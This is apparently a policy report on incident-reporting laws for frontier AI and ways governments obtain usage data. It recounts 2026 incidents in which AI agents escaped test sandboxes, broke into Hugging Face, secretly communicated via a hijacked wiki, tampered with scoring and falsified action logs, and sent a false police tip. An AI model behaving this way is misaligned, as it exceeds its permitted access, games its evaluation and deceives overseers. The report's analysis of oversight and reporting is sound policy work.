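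Some of this advice overlaps with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or played down, but these deadlines do not create a legal duty to report it.

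A federal rule on mandatory cyber incident reporting is close to completion and would cover some attacks by AI agents. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes earlier delays, including a missed legal deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

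The duty to report will fall on the victim. If an AI agent breaks into a power company, the company will have to report the intrusion but may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer may know exactly what its agent did and have no federal duty to tell anyone. CISA has expanded its voluntary reporting form to include details of the attacker's techniques, which could help investigators connect attacks on several victims.

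Congress could close this gap. CyberScoop has reported on a bill to create a federal body that would investigate hacks carried out by AI. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and it now plans to update its incident response guidelines and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.

### China's reporting rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider discovers a user doing something illegal with the service, it must restrict or suspend that user's service as appropriate, keep the records and report the activity. The measures set no deadline in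 hours or days.

These duties depend on whether something is illegal, not on how much harm it causes. They cover both a user planning a fraud and political content that the Chinese state prohibits. A chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine might make someone ill without clearly falling under either duty. The number of reports filed in China would therefore be a poor measure of how safe its AI systems are compared with Europe's.

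The Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, set much stricter deadlines. They apply to network operators, a term broad enough to include companies that offer AI services online. The measures cover incidents caused by attacks, software defects or human error, and sort them into four grades, of which operators must report the top three. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade, "relatively major", if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

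An operator of critical infrastructure must report to its sector's regulator and the police within one hour. Most other companies have four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace office. The report covers the affected system, the time and type of incident, the damage, the measures taken, a first analysis of the cause and any clues about the attacker. A company that does not have all this information in time can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. Companies must send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

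The measures also try to encourage honest reporting. A company that took reasonable precautions, responded properly and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. One that reports late, falsely or not at all faces heavier punishment if serious harm follows. The measures do not cover an agent that escapes from a test environment and disrupts nothing, because it does not reach the grade required for reporting.

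### How serious an incident should have to be

Arnold and Llerena want state laws to require reports of many more events. They argue that governments collect incident reports to learn how dangerous new kinds of events are, so the duty to report should not depend on the company already knowing this. Deception and loss of control would still require a report, but developers would also have to report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. The incident in which an agent deleted its log entry would probably have to be reported.

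They also argue that a report triggered only by mass casualties or enormous damage would add little to what governments and the public already knew. This is convincing for a disaster that kills 50 people, but less so for the bodily injuries in the first and third categories, because a single injury may never reach the news, and outsiders may not know that a model caused it. Still, reports required only after an injury come too late to prevent the first one.

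Lower reporting thresholds can create a lot of paperwork. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. If developers had 1,000 such incidents in a year and each full report took 40 hours of staff time, the reports would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 20 full-time employees. Officials would then have to read all the reports.

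A short notice could reduce this burden. If each notice takes half an hour, 1,000 notices take 500 hours. Officials could then request full reports on the 20 most worrying incidents, adding 800 hours. The total across all the companies would be 1,300 hours, less than one person's full-time work for a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for urgent cases, in which the company sends a simple notice first and a thorough report once it has dealt with the problem. For less urgent events, they favour periodic reports, which also put less pressure on companies to rush a safety assessment before releasing a model.

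The saving is worthwhile only if officials can use the notices to identify the right 20 incidents. If five of the 1,000 are dangerous and officials choose 20 at random, they have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. The notice therefore needs a few fields that indicate danger, such as whether the agent reached an outside system, whether it hid what it did and how long it ran before anyone noticed. California's form has no dedicated field for any of these.

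The burden of compliance also depends on who has to report. A frontier developer with thousands of employees can handle a few hundred hours of reporting work, but even one long form may be too much for a small shop. Lawmakers could require only a short form from small firms and more from the companies that hold the logs.

The legal risk of reporting candidly is harder to address. Voluntary reporting makes it worse, because companies that disclose problems attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring all developers to report removes some of that disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting companies combine and anonymise reports. This would protect companies that look for problems, but officials could no longer link incidents to a particular model. Confidential reports would avoid that drawback.

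Like published misuse figures, a reporting duty can reward companies for looking less hard if it covers only what their risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be. The deadlines in the EU and the US states have the same weakness because they start only when the company becomes aware of an incident or decides that one has occurred. A developer that takes three months to notice an escaped agent can still meet a 72-hour deadline. Lowering the reporting threshold does not help unless the law also sets minimum standards for monitoring.

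Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. A US state agency may receive the first sign of a threat to national security without the expertise to recognise it, and some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models. The AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A US agency could therefore learn about an incident at an American company from the Commission, if the two had signed such an agreement.

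On balance, cost and overload are stronger arguments against requiring long reports than against setting a low threshold for reporting. A government could require a brief, confidential notice of every significant control incident and reserve detailed reports, with tight deadlines, for the most serious ones. Nobody knows yet which minor events are useful warnings, so Arnold and Llerena would let regulators adjust the list of reportable events as they learn. A regulator might begin by requiring notice of every escape from a test environment, and later drop the common kinds once reports of them no longer provide new information.

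## How the reporting rules fared in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted on outside organisations' systems without being told to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Other OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests entered real organisations' systems, and other Anthropic models filed visa applications with the State Department and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. None of these incidents became public through a mandatory report.

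| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Whom the developer told, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 and 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the EU and law enforcement, undated | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| German wiki | Two months in spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before confirming it | EU, on a date the Commission withholds | Early September |
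| Intrusions in Anthropic's tests | First cases before 30 July | First cases by 30 July | EU, which then asked for more | 30 July to 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | US government, by October | October |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic in late September | Police in early October | October |

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the company publicly disclosed the break-in, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate the test. The next day they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably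 investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they shut the system down and made changes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

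The wiki case took longer to emerge. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found OpenAI agents had used the site for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although Reuters had established that its leaders knew weeks before they said anything. The company also filed an incident report with the European Commission. A spokesperson would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

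Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four intrusions in its cybersecurity tests that the company had disclosed since 30 July. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

In the visa and police cases, the affected organisation was a public body, so notifying it also meant notifying an authority. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, none of which the State Department had processed. According to Hoefer, the Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened most of that delay.

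### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

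This investigation corrected the first explanation of the attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Storing the answers more securely would therefore not remove the incentive to tamper with the scoring.

The researchers also found that agents had studied ways to falsify the records of their actions. Roughly 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small tests. The researchers estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers. Both findings are relevant to whether the law required a report.

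OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, or the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say they flagged any important removals that they knew of.

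The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR itself had described a much broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, and it could take weeks or months. Nobody outside OpenAI has published answers to those questions. OpenAI's technical report covers some of them, but the researchers' remit did not include checking it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that members of Congress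 have demanded key records from the company with little success.

### Applying California's test to the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 was in force when the breach happened. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

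Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, that it do so outside a test designed to produce deception, and that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena applied these three requirements to the breach in July.

On deception, they found the evidence unclear because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report has since shown that some did, so this element is probably met. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the controls or monitoring named in the law. But the falsified records described the agents' actions, and a developer would also use such records to monitor the agents.

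The second element depends on how narrowly one reads the exception for tests. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and they knew of nothing to suggest it was meant to produce deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior".

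The third element is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the dangers that can amount to a catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents carried out such an attack together. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the breach shows a materially greater risk.

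Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR published its evidence of concealment. The state therefore had to apply a test that depends on detailed facts before an outside investigation had established them, and SB 53 gave it no detailed report to work from. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

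OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

California would not have learned of the breach much sooner if the law had clearly required OpenAI to report the breach itself. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and published that finding the next day, while the state's 15-day deadline would have ended on 4 August. Officials would have gained more from a right to ask follow-up questions.

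### Whether EU duties cover a model that was never released

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the breach, as GovAI notes. The company has signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This one probably qualifies, because agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. If the five days began on 20 July, the report would have been due by 25 July.

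It is also unclear whether the Act covers the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI says the model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act may therefore not cover it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also doubts that the reporting rules cover the prototype.

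Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view, that the EU AI Act may apply to models a company uses only internally. Andrš considers this especially important because AI companies increasingly use their own systems to develop new ones. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

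The dispute may not need to be resolved in this case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market and some of its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A duty to report could therefore rest on that model, even though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. If the prototype had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it owed the EU no report, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been almost the same.

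Tech Policy Press points out that the AI Office could not have compelled answers in July, because the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only in August. The office then sent several developers requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

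Two other incidents show how uncertain the reporting duty remains. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, although TNW notes that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm there and it is unclear which duty the company was fulfilling. OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The number of reports the AI Office receives may therefore depend as much on how each company reads the law as on the number of incidents.

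### Harm from models in testing and internal use

The breach, the Anthropic intrusions and the visa applications all came from models in testing. None of the affected organisations was a customer or had agreed to take part in the tests. A government that collected data only on released products would have missed these events.

It would also have missed models in their more dangerous form. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Arnold and Llerena expect the most capable models to run inside AI companies first, often with fewer restrictions than customers get, and argue that governments need information about those models too.

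California's SB 53 can apply to internal use of a model, but it mostly requires reports only when someone is injured. The EU rules cover security breaches without injuries, but they may not apply to unreleased models. A law that applied to internal use and included breaches without injuries would cover a case like the Hugging Face incident, whichever model was responsible.

A simple rule would require a company to report whenever an agent acts without authorisation on a system outside the company, whether or not the company has released the model. The rule would cover the breach, the intrusions and the visa applications, and companies could tell whether it applied without estimating catastrophic risk. But it would not cover the events of 5 July, when the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems, so a government would still need a separate rule for near misses.

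Without such rules, an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. Meta later disclosed that its agents had also acted without authorisation.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief recommends seven changes to the reporting rules. The incidents support some of them much better than others.

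| Recommendation | Most relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's warnings from May to early July | Strong |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face, Anthropic's tests and the visa applications | Strong |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI's limits on METR's work | Strong |
| Make it easier to attribute agents | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it | Moderate |
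| Specify which data developers must preserve | Small gaps in the records METR received | Weak |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | No case shows that fear of liability delayed a report | Weak |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's repairs in July failed within days | Strong for checking, weaker for sharing |

The argument for reporting near misses is strongest in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in late May, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. But officials would also have had to recognise what the report meant. In early July, OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other, although they had far more information than a short report would contain.

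The same case shows why someone should check fixes. OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. An independent reviewer might have found the weakness before the restart, or at least asked why the agents were communicating. The evidence for sharing lessons is less direct. Several developers had similar failures, but some of these may have happened before there was a lesson to share.

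With better attribution, Hugging Face would have learned of OpenAI's involvement sooner. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, so an identifier would mainly have helped the investigation. An identifier might have mattered more in the police case, because a tip that identified its sender as an AI agent could have led officers to contact Anthropic in July. Agents that break rules may also remove their identifiers, which limits what this recommendation could achieve.

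The incidents give less support to a legal duty to preserve data, because OpenAI kept most of what the investigators needed. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity. Most records had small gaps, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. A legal duty could still matter if a company were less cooperative. The agents also experimented with falsifying records, which is a good reason to store logs where agents cannot change them.

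### Candid reports as evidence in court

Developers may hesitate to disclose information that increases their legal exposure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore proposed a safe harbour to protect those that take part in a reporting system. It also suggested that under a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they reported in good faith.

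Detailed incident reports now carry a real legal risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation after the Hugging Face breach, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had published a dated list of earlier warnings in August, which would interest a plaintiff trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have been safer.

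Pressure on developers to be open about incidents is also growing. Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

The incidents of 2026 do not show that fear of lawsuits has stopped any company from disclosing an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a great deal without a safe harbour. OpenAI's leaders kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, but the reason is not public. A broad safe harbour would also give companies less reason to stop a test after an alert, because they could avoid liability by filing a report.

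A compromise would keep a confidential report out of court but still allow the company's logs and emails as evidence. This might avoid most of that drawback, because California could still try to prove what OpenAI knew on 27 June and 5 July. The rule would not protect a technical report that a company publishes voluntarily, so some companies might tell the regulator more and the public less. The regulator would then need to publish the main lessons itself.

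## Other ways for governments to obtain the data

No incident law requires anyone to report that a hospital has switched to a new model for note-taking, because the switch is not an incident. A government that wants to track such changes has to get integration and usage data in other ways.

| Route | Legal basis | Example | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary feed | Agreement with the company | Payment data sent to the UK's Office for National Statistics | Regular totals from willing firms |
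| Compulsory statistics | UK Digital Economy Act 2017 and older laws | The UK's Annual Business Survey | Comparable answers from many firms |
| Information request | EU AI Act, Article 91 | AI Office questions to developers in 2026 | Documents and answers on compliance |
| Special order | US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Orders to seven companion chatbot companies in 2025 | Detailed answers from named firms |
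| Monitoring plan | EU AI Act, Article 72 | None yet required | Performance data that the provider keeps |
| User count | EU Digital Services Act, Article 24 | ChatGPT's search function | One total every six months |
| Registry | EU AI Act, Article 49; Chinese rules | China's list of generative AI services | Names of systems and the firms responsible |
| Researcher access | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Studies of large online platforms | Data for one approved project |
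| Embedded assessor | Contract with the company | METR at Anthropic | Findings, after redaction |

### What companies disclose by choice

Companies voluntarily publish little about how much people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item of information a company disclosed adequately. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers the products, businesses and governments that use a model. None gave detailed statistics on how much its main model is used.

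The fall from 58 to 41 does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The drop in participation is clearer evidence. Seven of the 23 companies they contacted submitted a report on themselves, compared with 14 the year before. Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models, declined. One company argued that this type of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to other businesses.

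Even a good score may leave a regulator with no numbers, because a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. IBM and Writer, which scored well on use and impact, both said they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what. A regulator can still use such an answer to identify whom to ask next.

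Some companies have since published more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed over 150 documents about 13 organisations and found more public information on AI use than ever before. It could not determine how common harms and serious incidents were. It also found that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws, so a government may learn more while the public does not.

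### Voluntary feeds and the companies that stay out

Simply asking companies for information can lead them to disclose more. When the index's researchers first asked companies to write their own reports, in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The UK and US AI safety institutes have used voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues suggest extending those agreements to post-release data. A host could, for example, send monthly totals of requests and tokens by industry, much as payment companies send the Office for National Statistics regular totals of card spending. This needs no new law, and the two sides can quickly revise the categories when products change. Regular reports are also better than occasional requests for measuring trends, as long as the definitions stay the same.

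The weakness is that companies with awkward figures have the most reason to refuse. Suppose a government wants to know what share of chatbot conversations involve minors. Companies that carry 70 million of the 100 million daily conversations take part, and 4% of their conversations (2.8 million) involve minors. The companies that carry the other 30 million refuse. They include several companion apps popular with teenagers, and 12% of their conversations (3.6 million) involve minors. The government would get a figure of 4%, but the share across all conversations is 6.4%.

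The true share is 6.4%. A government that applied the volunteers' 4% to the whole market would estimate 4 million conversations a day instead of 6.4 million, missing more than a third. If it made no assumption about the companies that refused, it could say only that the share was between 2.8% and 32.8%.

Companies can also stop volunteering data, which can change the average even if usage stays the same. Suppose the volunteers carry 70 million conversations, 4% of them with minors. If a company with 10 million conversations, 10% of them with minors, leaves, the average falls to 3%. A statistical office should therefore publish how much of the market its data covers, and recalculate earlier figures using only the companies that remain. It could also use a legal power to get one set of figures from the companies that refused, to show how much they differ from the volunteers.

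### Compulsory surveys and orders

In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require large and medium-sized businesses to supply data it needs for official statistics. The office already runs compulsory business surveys, including the Annual Business Survey, under a 1947 law. It could therefore require hosts to report their volumes by industry, or require a sample of employers to say which AI products they use.

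Requiring companies to respond removes most of the selection bias, but a host still cannot report information it lacks, such as which industries use its customers' products. The 2017 power does not cover small businesses, including some start-ups that build AI applications. Confidentiality rules also generally stop the office from giving a regulator a named company's figures. The power is therefore useful for measuring adoption across the economy but poorly suited to investigating one firm.

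Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. In 2026, the Commission's AI Office used its new powers to question several developers, including about how they monitor the use of their models.

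The Commission has to connect each request to a duty in the Act, so it cannot use Article 91 for a general survey of the AI economy. But the Act gives it some reasons to ask about adoption. The number of registered users is one of the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

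The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information without suspecting a company of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to file special reports. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots people may use as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how the companies:

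- make money from users' engagement
- process what users write and generate replies
- develop and approve chatbot characters
- test for and monitor harm before and after release
- reduce harm, especially to children
- tell users and parents about risks and data collection
- enforce age limits and other rules
- use or share personal information from conversations.

The answers would give the commission much more than a count of users. For example, it could compare how each company identifies children with what that company does after identifying one.

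The process is slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took about a year, from January 2024 to January 2025. Even within a year, a company can replace the model that its answers describe.

The orders also reach few companies. US agencies generally need clearance from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more firms the same questions, which gives the commission a reason to limit its orders to nine firms. The maker of Replika, a well-known companion app, did not receive one of the 2025 orders. Special orders therefore suit a market with a few large suppliers, or a problem that a regulator already knows about.

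### Monitoring plans, user counts and registries

Routine duties save governments from writing a new order each time. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must follow a written plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Examining these interactions might have revealed the mistake in the earlier example, where one hospital program misread another's scores.

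In practice, the duty will start when the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. No provider has had to use a plan under the Act yet, so nobody knows how well the plans will work.

Stein and colleagues describe Article 72 as a duty to report metrics, but the provider keeps the data, and authorities see the monitoring plan and the results mainly when they ask. The provider also depends on deployers to share outcomes, such as which applicants were hired. A regulator could improve on this by asking every provider of hiring software for the same few figures each year.

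The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly active users in the EU at least every six months, so governments can get this figure without requesting it. OpenAI reported about 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, up from about 41.3 million for the six months to March. The European Commission can formally designate services with 45 million or more users, which must then assess risks, undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers data.

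A user count shows when a service has become large enough to deserve attention, but not what people do there. The figure of 120.4 million covers only ChatGPT's search function and excludes businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Some of the increase may have come from ChatGPT searching the web more often, which could add people to the count even if they asked the same questions as before. How much data a designation yields depends on whether it covers only the search function or the whole chatbot, because many of the conversations that worry regulators, such as those about suicide, may not involve a search.

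A registry is a central list of models or systems and the companies responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would have to register each model before releasing it. Each entry would describe the developer, the model's size, training and functions, test results, and how the developer monitors the model in use. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To enforce registration, governments would fine developers that did not comply a percentage of their turnover and require other companies to check that a model was registered before using it.

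Governments have long used registries in other industries. Makers of medical devices register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and chemical suppliers in the EU register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. China requires some public generative AI services to file with the authorities, which had listed 346 by the end of March 2025. The EU's AI Act will create a database of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use certain systems must also register in it.

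Registries mainly help a regulator find the right company. If five lending products depend on a faulty model, registry entries that named the model would let officials contact the companies behind all five. But neither the EU database nor McKernon and colleagues' proposal includes the volume of use, so a system with ten customers would look much like one with 10,000. The chemicals registry bases its threshold on quantity, and an AI registry could similarly collect volume of use in broad bands, which would reveal less to competitors than exact figures. Two updates a year may also be too few for products whose developers change models every few months.

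### Data for outside researchers

Researchers can study questions that an agency has not thought of or lacks the staff to pursue. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. National regulators have been able to process these requests since October 2025.

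The right covers only services that the Commission has designated, so researchers could not use it to demand data from the maker of a CV-screening tool. A platform that lacks the requested data can ask the regulator to change the request, as can one for which access would endanger security or trade secrets. A legal right does not guarantee cooperation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

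Researchers don't need permission to measure what is visible from outside a company. Stein and colleagues note that some have used SimilarWeb, a company that estimates website traffic. Such estimates can show whether a chatbot's audience is growing and how its size compares with rivals', including those that refuse to publish figures. A statistical office could use them to estimate how much of the market its voluntary feed misses. But they leave out AI inside other products, and they don't show whether people use a chatbot for homework or a diagnosis.

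### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which had also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI named four groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

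| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Whether models try to subvert controls |
| Time | Eleven weeks for one report | Six weeks | Four months |
| Publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |

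METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on employees' use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which no survey or user count could have shown. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

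The British Parliament could not get that evidence either. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because competitors could use the information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Redaction does not always matter this much. METR ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR could also tell readers that something was missing. AI companies might redact usage totals less than research methods, which are probably among their most valuable secrets.

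OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no government is guaranteed to receive them.

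Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to its employees. Assessors at Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

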